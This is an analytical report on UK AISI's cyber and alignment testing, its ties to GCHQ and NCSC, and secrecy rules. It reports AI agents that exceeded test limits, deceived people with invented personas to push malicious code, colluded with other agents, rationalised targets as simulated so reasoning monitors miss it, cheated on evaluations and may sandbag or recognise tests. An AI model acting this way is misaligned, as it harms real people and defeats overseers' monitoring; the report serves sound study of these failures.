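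AISI's in-house agenda shows why the division between cyber work and alignment research may be hard to make out. Its Autonomous Systems team studies whether models can get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they are inclined to try. The team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which researchers start with a disaster, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers, and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong for it to happen. They then break down the skills a model would need into smaller ones and write a task to test each. They built 50 of these tasks for self-replication.

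One of the team's planned projects, to be run with AISI's cyber team, would test whether a model could break into its developer's network and take its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A budget could correctly list the project under either cyber attacks or loss of control.

### The incident of July 2026

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, has to find out whether it will misbehave. In July 2026, AISI set out to measure capability and found striking evidence about whether models will misbehave.

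UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes an exercise comparing two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks), in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge a total of 122 times. AISI had given the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had been acting against real people and organisations, and stopped the tests within an hour.

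AISI's review found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The other two occurred in one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

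The agents deceived people to finish the task, though no one had told them to. AISI's account is fairly critical of its own handling of the tests. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. The instructions did not rule out using the internet against real people. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and was slow to reconsider. These mistakes do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

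Narayan told The Indian Express that finding and sharing new behaviour like this was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". That is generous, because the test had a different purpose and general network monitoring caught the behaviour after it had gone on for up to three days. There had also been a warning on 21 July, a week before the discovery, when AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

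Even so, the accident helps show why cyber tests are useful for studying alignment. They give a model a hard goal, a lot of time, powerful tools and a tempting way to break the rules, a combination few other tests offer.

### Why the model did it

Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to do so, the problem was little more than a confusing test. AISI spent part of the autumn checking this and published the results in October.

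A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces its working record with a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary from just before the attack on the open-source project and added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on with the task, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

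After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers were that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with an order not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Operators would usually put such an order in the main instructions, not in a summary, so the last result may overstate how often a model would ignore them.

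Mythos 5 was the worst, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The finding depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The paper's explanation is "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But many human programmers use coding assistants and would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and every instance they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the model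 were simply careless, some of its errors should have pointed the other way. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is not a good explanation.

This matters for oversight because companies often monitor their models by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. A monitor may not flag a model's behaviour if the model has written "these people are simulated". After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic had concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

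The evidence is still indirect because Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. The researchers worked closely with Anthropic, though AISI has given the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, for a separate review.

The experiment gives defenders of AISI's present approach a good argument. Mythos 5 would have scored decently on a questionnaire about ethics, but researchers saw the problem only when they watched it work on a difficult cyber task.

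### The simulations with GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case. It built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed several times at a hacking challenge with a stated target, and could try to reach that target through somebody else's software. Nobody asks the model to do this, and that software is outside the task's limits.

AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, on 28 September 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The October paper by Järviniemi and colleagues gives slightly different figures for the two models, 32 and 7 per cent, and covers six others. Mythos 5 reached 60 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8 per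 cent, and the other four models were at 1 per cent or below.

OpenAI's models appear to be getting worse, since GPT-5.5, which came before GPT-5.6 Sol, scored zero. Skill may be part of the reason, because GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, which suggests it might have gone further if it could. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra held back, they mostly said the attack was harmful or out of bounds, but they went through with it more often.

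It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the real world. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra's output correctly stated that the results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it had identified a setting where nobody could get hurt. AISI responds that the attacks broke the rules of the task either way. That is fair, but breaking rules in a simulation the model has identified as one is less worrying than doing so on the open internet.

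In OpenAI's own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because OpenAI summarised results across many situations, while AISI chose one that had already gone wrong. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore does not measure Astra's general rate of misbehaviour.

The low scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were taking an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may just be better at recognising tests.

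### NCSC's response

The NCSC, the signals agency's side of the partnership, responded in August 2026. In a statement, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose". He said that developers and users of AI need strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and plans for unexpected events, and that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. He also recommended the usual cyber security basics.

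Whitehouse's advice is sensible, and the remark about detection applied to AISI, which had discovered its own incident afterwards. AISI is tightening internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent as it works. But the advice is about containing a model that misbehaves. Whitehouse didn't ask why a model would invent people to deceive a stranger, or how a developer might train one that wouldn't.

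Researchers were similarly split over the Hugging Face break-in. RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes one group who saw a security failure that better containment could prevent, and another who saw a model with the wrong goals. NCSC's statement fits the first view, as one would expect from a cyber security agency. AISI did both kinds of work after July. It rebuilt its test environment, and its alignment researchers spent months on the model's behaviour.

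The containment view can contribute more to alignment than its critics sometimes acknowledge. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued that testing before release could no longer be the main means of control. It recommended putting more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and responding to incidents. Cyber defenders have decades of experience in monitoring and incident response, so an institute worried about loss of control has good reason to hire them.

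### What a cyber-led programme would miss

If AISI had had only its cyber teams and NCSC's advice, it would probably still have found the July incident, since security staff did find it. It would have blocked internet access and written better instructions, and it might well have done nothing more. Those fixes would have ended the incidents, at least in AISI's own tests, but the model would still have tended to reason its way past limits, and that tendency would have been harder to see.

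Some kinds of misalignment would never set off a security alarm because they involve no malicious code or strange network traffic. A model that helps with safety research could quietly do the work badly, or a model could deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it ran an exercise that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. A programme that chose its subjects based on what attackers do would have little reason to start studying either problem.

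Cyber tests also cover only a small part of what models are used for. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond hacking challenges. A model that rationalises to win a challenge might or might not do the same when it prepares a company's accounts or gives medical advice, and more cyber tests won't settle that. AISI's cyber ranges are also simulations, so when a model in one of them says that its targets are fake, researchers have to work out whether it is making excuses or is right.

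The biggest gap is in research on how to make models aligned in the first place. Of the 13 posts on alignment, control and autonomy on AISI's blog in the year to August 2026, 12 are about measuring, explaining or containing bad behaviour. Only the announcement of the Alignment Project grants is mainly about finding ways to align models. AISI may do more of this work than its blog suggests, and paying outsiders to do it could be a good use of public money. Still, the pattern fits a more modest version of the critics' complaint, that security-minded institutions are good at catching models that misbehave but contribute less to research on building models that behave well.

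It is much harder to show that a signals agency caused the pattern. AISI's founding plan made evaluation its main job in 2023, before the institute was renamed and before anyone from GCHQ ran it. Its public alignment research has not declined since then, in number or in share, so there is no visible loss to attribute to an agency. Alignment research might have grown even faster if AISI had spent less on cyber work, but nobody outside the institute can check that.

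Even if AISI moved its whole cyber budget to alignment, it still could not compel companies to supply information about how they train their models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 behaved as it did because its training rewarded finishing tasks, but they could not confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

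## What intelligence expertise adds to the testing of frontier models

Defenders of the agencies' involvement say that state testers need secret knowledge to judge what malicious users could do with a frontier model. This argument is strong for tests on nuclear weapons and reasonable for chemical and biological weapons. It is weakest for cyber attacks, which is a problem for their case because GCHQ and CSE know that subject best. NCSC does improve AISI's cyber tests, but mainly because it knows how real organisations protect their networks, and much of that knowledge isn't secret.

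### Why only governments might be able to run these tests

In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology claimed that only governments could run national security tests, but it didn't explain how those tests would incorporate the sensitive knowledge they require.

A criminal gang may already write good malware but be unable to get from the first computer it infects to the rest of a company's network. Such a gang would gain little from a model that writes malware and a lot from one that guides it across the network. A tester who doesn't know where the gang gets stuck could easily measure the wrong skill, and so raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. People who investigate attacks or spy on attackers are the most likely to know where attackers get stuck, and they can share some of what they know only with people who hold security clearances.

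The argument for involving GCHQ is about more than talent. A company could hire equally skilled hackers and still not know what GCHQ has learned about a hostile state's methods.

DSIT's other reasons had nothing to do with secrets. It said that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, that most testing took place inside companies where nobody else could check the results, and that a state tester would be free of commercial pressure. These are good reasons to have a public tester, but they all apply equally to one with no intelligence links. DSIT also expected tests of misuse to draw on expertise from "inside and outside of government", so it can't have thought all the relevant knowledge was secret.

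### From threat scenario to report

The AI Security Institute outlined its cyber evaluations in its May 2025 agenda. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the cyber team's work, Ghanem (2025) explained how some of the steps worked in practice.

1. Threat scenario. AISI works with NCSC, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (a government-backed partnership) and other security partners to identify ways AI could cause serious harm through cyber attacks. Its examples are attacks on critical national infrastructure and the growth of profitable cybercrime.
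2. Capabilities. AISI works out what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to happen, and how skilled a person would have to be to get that help from the model.
3. Tasks. AISI writes or commissions tests of those abilities. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. AISI had more than 80 automated tests by May 2025. It orders its own partly because competitors post the solutions to public challenges online, where models may have read them.
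4. Human baseline. AISI times experts on the same tasks to find out how hard they are. By May 2026 it had done this for over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
5. Expert probing. Specialists sit down with the model and see how much they can get out of it. They may give hints to find the least human help it needs, or play an unskilled attacker and ask it what to do next.
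6. Report. AISI gives its findings to the developer, to officials and to national security partners. NCSC turns some of them into advice for businesses.

The agenda's section on cyber misuse names NCSC only at the first step, although security partners also receive results at the end. NCSC has since become involved in the third step too. AISI consulted it on a series of harder tests built after April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

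### The Last Ones and its successors

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so even a failed run produces a useful score. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

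Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, by the estimate in the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

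The table adds later results from two other ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy simulates a well-protected company that does commercial research.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Spring 2026 |
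| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the lower figure for GPT-5.5, and the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the higher one. Ten runs is a small sample, and chance could easily produce a gap as wide as that between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so the improvement is probably real. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol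 and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing The Last Ones by the summer, and a test can't distinguish between the best models once nearly all of them pass it.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to their network. Success on The Last Ones doesn't show that a model could break into a bank, because the test network has no staff defending it and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms.

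### What an outside team could have built

Very little in The Last Ones seems to require secret information. The models worked with Kali Linux, a free operating system full of hacking tools that anybody can download. Scoring doesn't require secret information either, because it depends only on whether the model reaches the database.

An outside security company, the American firm SpecterOps, did much of the work on the cyber ranges. In a statement on the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, AISI thanks SpecterOps for its expertise in "designing and building" them. The company also uses the page to sell dozens of ready-made attack scenarios to other customers.

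Ghanem said good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges were also designed to train people, often by teaching one weakness at a time. So AISI had shortages of skilled people and suitable products that money can fix.

Ghanem also said that if there were an easy way to learn where real malicious users get stuck, AISI should use that as well, but that without it, realistic ranges were probably the best approach. Defenders of the agencies' involvement say they can contribute this kind of information. Ghanem may not have been free to mention secret help in a public talk, and he was speaking in early 2025. Still, it sounds as though AISI built ranges partly to make up for intelligence it didn't have or couldn't easily get.

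NCSC's contribution is easier to see in the Zero Energy range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and NCSC helped review its security architecture. The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, endpoint protection (software that looks for attacks on each machine) and a dedicated computer for administrators. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. The models had no login details, and AISI told them only to take control of the research network.

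Someone who has seen hundreds of company networks is well placed to judge whether a simulated one has realistic defences. That experience also helps them interpret the test result. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices NCSC commonly sees. AISI could not have drawn that conclusion from its score alone. Large private security firms also see many networks, but NCSC deals with attacks on government and industry across the whole country.

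NCSC's involvement did not guarantee that the test was free of errors. A faulty router setting let the models pass as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside, which gave them an easier start than AISI intended. The error doesn't show that NCSC did a poor job, because reviewing a design isn't the same as checking every router.

AISI's security connections also did not keep it from underestimating the models. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Five hours was the model's fastest run. Its median run took about 15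 hours and cost $168.

NCSC can also offer access to real government systems, which no simulation provides. Together with DSIT, it runs the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which is exploring how to use frontier models to defend government networks, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. An outside team could copy The Last Ones, but it wouldn't have the authority to try a model on a ministry's network.

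### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

How much a tester needs secret information depends largely on how the model's answers can be checked. In a cyber test, the tester can check the result against the network itself. For Zero Energy, the model had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password, and anyone with the correct value could check it. A tester can't build a bomb to check an answer about bomb design, and so has to compare the answer with what weapons scientists know, much of which governments keep secret. A physicist without a clearance might mistake a confident but wrong answer for a working design, or miss one correct detail that would save a weapons programme months of work.

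The American government has experience of this kind of testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the two had since built a classifier, a program meant to detect conversations about making a nuclear weapon without blocking students who ask about nuclear power or medicine. It was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests.

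The NNSA used its secret knowledge to write a list of warning signs that Anthropic's technical staff could see, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. The NNSA did not have to hand over weapon designs. This case is probably the best evidence for the defenders, because it is hard to see how Anthropic could have written a reliable list by itself. But the NNSA is not a signals agency, so its success is only weak evidence of what GCHQ could add.

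Chemical and biological testing falls between the nuclear and cyber cases. Much of the science is in textbooks and journals, so an outside group can test whether a model knows it. Some models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which summarises the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many people at universities could write and mark such a test.

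Secret knowledge matters more for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon than for testing whether it knows biology. Testers need to know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and whether a model's suggestion would solve those problems. In Britain, this is the field of the Ministry of Defence's scientists, not GCHQ. AISI publishes little about its methods in this area, so outsiders can't check how often secret knowledge changed a result.

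Even so, some of this work is public. UK AISI published two biology studies in October 2026. One examined whether removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data makes the model safer, and found that the protection worked but might not survive further training. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the tools won't achieve much.

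### What testers outside government have done

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It checked this trend against METR's measurements of the length of software tasks models can complete, which implied a doubling every 4.2 months. The two sets of tasks test different skills, so the agreement only partially supports AISI's estimate. Even so, AISI considered an outside group's data good enough to compare with its own.

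The private company Irregular is a closer comparison because it works on cyber attacks. It tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI then reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every run that finished.

The two testers used different targets, and AISI's models benefited from the faulty router, so the results do not clearly favour the state tester. AISI also allowed very long attempts, and GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours. An earlier study by AISI and Irregular found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do, so the longer runs may explain more of the difference than any secret knowledge does.

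Irregular also tested whether models could evade detection, which Zero Energy largely left out. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, although Astra was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Zero Energy ran automated protection but had no security team watching for intruders, and Haigh warned that its result was no evidence that a model could evade a good security team. Irregular's private test is therefore more useful to a company executive who wants to know whether a model would get caught.

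Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tested how much skill an attacker needs by having Anthropic's Claude Code carry out attacks. They used simple prompts that drew on no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that publicly available models had put complex attacks within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This directly answers the question AISI asks at its second step, about the expertise an attacker needs.

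The results show that people can do serious cyber testing outside government. They don't prove that a military or intelligence background is useless, since security firms often hire people from those units.

AISI favours work that suits a government research body, but its advantage in cyber ranges can't come mainly from secret information. Its clearer advantages are that it sees models before release, can test them with safeguards switched off and has no product to sell.

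### Advice on tests and influence over priorities

Needing advisers with clearances doesn't mean AISI should let their agencies help decide what it studies. NCSC can tell AISI whether a simulated network has realistic defences, but knowing about networks isn't enough to decide whether AISI should spend five months on that network or on ways to catch models that underperform on purpose. The NNSA helped Anthropic with one danger without needing a say in the rest of the company's research.

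In practice, expertise affects priorities even when nobody gives an order. Ghanem said that his team had cut back on controlled studies of fraud and spear phishing (messages that trick a particular person into giving something away). He thought these risks were real but already well supported by evidence, and the team chose other work to suit its "skills and shape". AISI did later publish a way to test how much models help with fraud and cybercrime. But an institute full of network specialists, with easy access to NCSC, will find another network test easier to start than a study of how pensioners respond to scam messages.

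An agency could plausibly influence AISI this way, but the influence would be hard to trace back to it, because AISI would drift in the same direction if it hired all its network specialists from banks. A sensible precaution would be for people outside the cyber team to decide how much cyber testing AISI does before security advisers get involved.

### Why developers give AISI their models

Another claim is that developers let AISI test unreleased models because it has ties to the intelligence agencies. If so, weakening its ties to GCHQ would also reduce its access to those models.

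The public record suggests that companies cooperate with testing mostly for ordinary political reasons. After dealing with the prime minister's office, leading companies promised AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their models, and DSIT hoped in 2023 that they would do the same for the new institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have since signed broader agreements with the British government, all of which commit them to working with the AI Security Institute. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Companies can expect free expert testing and some goodwill from a government that might otherwise regulate them, which would be reason enough to take part.

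The timing doesn't rule out a role for the agencies, because the taskforce's advisory board already included national security figures before it passed to AISI. Comparing AISI with other testers is more useful. Its American counterpart, then part of the Commerce Department, joined it in testing new versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Irregular, a private company, tested GPT-6 Astra. Developers are clearly willing to work with testers outside the intelligence agencies.

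Intelligence ties did not guarantee access to American frontier models. GCHQ has one of the closest relationships of any foreign agency with its American counterpart, but the Trump administration still blocked foreign testing bodies from accessing them for a time.

Ties to the agencies may matter more for the kind of access AISI gets. OpenAI's models attempted Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. A company that hands over a model in that state wants to know that the tester can keep it secure, and NCSC's help might reassure it. But AISI was still testing models without safeguards after its own security incident in July 2026, so a perfect record can't have been a condition. The claim that these ties affect access is a guess unless a developer says that it gave AISI something it would have refused a body without GCHQ's backing.

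### Who chooses the threats

AISI starts its testing method with threat scenarios. If a harm isn't in any scenario, AISI defines no capabilities for it, writes no tasks and has no score to publish. Critics can therefore object that even purely technical advice from a security agency determines what the institute measures. People who spend their careers on criminal gangs and hostile states will naturally imagine faster versions of what those groups already do.

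AISI's cyber plan gives attacks on infrastructure and profitable cybercrime as its examples, which fits this worry. A man who uses a chatbot to break into his former partner's phone is also misusing AI for a cyber attack, but he is neither a state nor a business. AISI may have good reason to give such cases lower priority, since it looks for severe and widespread harm. A list of known adversaries also has no obvious place for a model that attacks strangers without being asked, as happened in July 2026.

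The choice of scenario also affects the scoring. The Last Ones measures progress towards taking over a network, so a model that sets off every alarm can score as well as one that goes undetected. RAND's researchers point out that testing only attacks also leaves out how AI helps defenders. A rising score shows that attackers have a better tool, but not whether networks are less safe overall.

Dropping threat scenarios would make testing worse, because testers would fall back on whatever was easy to measure. Ghanem complained that public capture-the-flag challenges mostly involve Linux servers and hidden text, while real attackers also have to deal with Windows, misleading clues and hours of boring exploration. AISI's experts also do some open-ended probing, trying things that no automated test covers. In Zero Energy, AISI went further and left the models to find their own way in. The goal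 was still chosen for them, but the route didn't come from a list of known attacks.

Having more people write the scenarios would answer the objection better than removing NCSC from the process. Irregular already writes its own scenarios for *CyScenarioBench*, using diagrams that set out what each stage of an attack requires. If AISI ran the same models on scenarios from NCSC and from an independent group, it could see how much the results depend on who wrote the scenarios. In 2023, DSIT said the institute might support a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines to help assess risks. Such a panel could write scenarios alongside NCSC.

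## What is kept secret, and what secrecy protects and costs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published only examples of the threat scenarios it draws up with NCSC, so outsiders can't judge the full list. AISI says it left material out of its 2025 research agenda because its work is sensitive. Most of the gaps in its public record are probably due mainly to dangerous material and the interests of the companies whose models it tests, rather than to demands from the intelligence agencies. The agencies' involvement clearly adds legal protection for secrecy, because freedom of information law lets officials withhold anything GCHQ supplies, whether or not its release would harm anyone.

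### Four reasons for silence

State classification protects what a government knows about its adversaries and how it found out. This affects AISI when it works out, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to real harm. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 blog post, doing this in detail often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. If GCHQ had learned from intercepted messages that a gang couldn't get past a certain defence, publishing a scenario built around that defence might alert the gang to the interception.

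An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm. It need not be a state secret, since a university biologist could discover one. This is probably why AISI left the details of its work on dual-use science out of the agenda. The anthrax test is a clearer example. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that provided the recipe. Yet the same report, carried by The Indian Express, names OpenAI's newest ChatGPT as the product from which the same AISI team got hacking tips in about six hours. If the newspaper had been trying to spare companies embarrassment, it would have had to leave out both names.

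AISI keeps some commercial information confidential because developers lend it models they haven't released. When AISI published its first test results in May 2024, it called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers didn't know which models these were or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. AISI's October post gave the number of models as four, and without names it is hard to tell why the number differs.

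Commercial interests may be a reason for secrecy even where disclosure would pose no hazard. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment on bias in which researchers asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, but only 13 per cent of the time when told the parents were less affluent. AISI published the set-up and results but didn't name the model, although nobody could have used the name to hurt anyone. It may have been protecting the developer, or it may not have thought the name mattered.

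Officials also withhold information at their discretion, because releasing it would be awkward or because the law lets them. In September 2024 someone asked DSIT about the guests, budget and use of public money for an invitation-only AISI conference in San Francisco. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records that the department replied within a week and released part of the information. A conference budget has no obvious connection with weapons or spying, whatever the department's reasons for withholding the rest.

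Much of what AISI withholds about its methods has a different cause from these four. In February 2024 it said it kept the details confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. A developer that had the test questions could train its model on the answers, and the score would be a poor measure of the model's ability. A university with no security links would have to protect its questions for the same reason.

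These reasons also expire at different times. A company has less reason to hide a model's name once it has released the model. A flaw in a model's safeguards is much less dangerous after the developer fixes it, and test questions need no protection once AISI stops using them. But a working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous, and a state secret can last for decades. AISI's general statements don't separate these reasons, which makes it difficult to tell when a particular withheld detail should be published. In most cases, AISI could state its reason for withholding a detail without revealing it.

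### From the laboratory to the public

Few people see a result at first, even inside AISI. AISI divides its staff into groups with named members, who see only what their role requires. It gives a separate code name to each main AI company and to each test of an unreleased model.

AISI tells the developer about worrying abilities and weak safeguards so that the developer can fix them. It holds back its full testing method, and it wants guarantees that the developer won't log what AISI's testers ask the model. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security, and it doesn't appear to have published an answer since. A developer could therefore know less than British officials about one of the abilities of its own model.

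Within government, AISI's agenda prioritises policymakers in the rest of the British government, the American government and national security partners. The public record doesn't show what, if anything, AISI removes from a result before it reaches ministers or the agencies. Ministers usually want conclusions rather than test transcripts, so specialists at NCSC may well see more than they do, but that is a guess.

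Allied institutes may learn things about AISI's methods that it keeps from developers, but may see fewer results from unreleased models. The United States is the closest partner, with a 2024 agreement that covers joint tests and shared access to models. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The work AISI describes with other allies is mostly on testing methods, such as a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, though its 2026 agreement with Australia also covers research findings.

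AISI said in 2024 that it would publish some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. As far as outsiders can tell, it mainly withholds the test questions, the model's dangerous answers and, in its early reports, the model's name. It often still publishes the scores. For example, AISI reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023, but it did not publish the questions.

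That seems a sensible way to publish hazardous research, and it makes the omission of dual-use science from the 2025 agenda harder to defend. The AI Security Institute could at least have described the aims of the work and the general kinds of test. It later covered scientific abilities in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its evaluations, but this was published in December 2025, two years after testing began.

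### Freedom of information and GCHQ

The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives people a right to ask British public bodies for information they hold. GCHQ is outside the Act, so anyone who wants to know what it told AISI has to ask AISI's parent department. But the department can withhold most of this information under Section 23, which exempts anything that GCHQ or another listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, and anything that relates to such a body.

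According to *Section 23*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, officials using the exemption don't have to show that release would do harm or, except for some historical records, weigh the public interest. NCSC gets the same protection despite its public role because its legal powers are GCHQ's, as ICO (2023) acknowledged in a memorandum with NCSC.

Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act can apply even when disclosure would do no harm. The Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of GCHQ's address, which is on a government website. It says that if someone asked the Home Office whether it held the address, section 23 would technically allow the department to refuse to confirm or deny that it did.

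Section 24 covers information that has no link to a listed security body. Officials can withhold it only if national security requires them to and the public interest favours secrecy. ICO's *Section 24* broadly describes the first condition as met when releasing the information would make the country or its citizens more vulnerable to a threat.

Suppose AISI and NCSC write a joint report on how well an unreleased model attacks a simulated hospital network. NCSC supplies a chapter on weaknesses it has found in real hospitals, and AISI supplies the model's scores. A researcher then asks the department for a copy.

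1. Officials decide whether to admit that they have the report. If AISI has already mentioned it in public, the ICO would encourage them to confirm it. Otherwise they can refuse to confirm or deny, provided that an answer would probably reveal something about GCHQ.
2. They remove NCSC's chapter. Section 23 covers all of it, however harmless the contents.
3. They decide whether AISI's scores "relate to" GCHQ. The ICO interprets those words widely, but it accepts that some links are too remote and expects officials to consider separating such material. The scores have a reasonable chance of passing if they make sense without NCSC's chapter.
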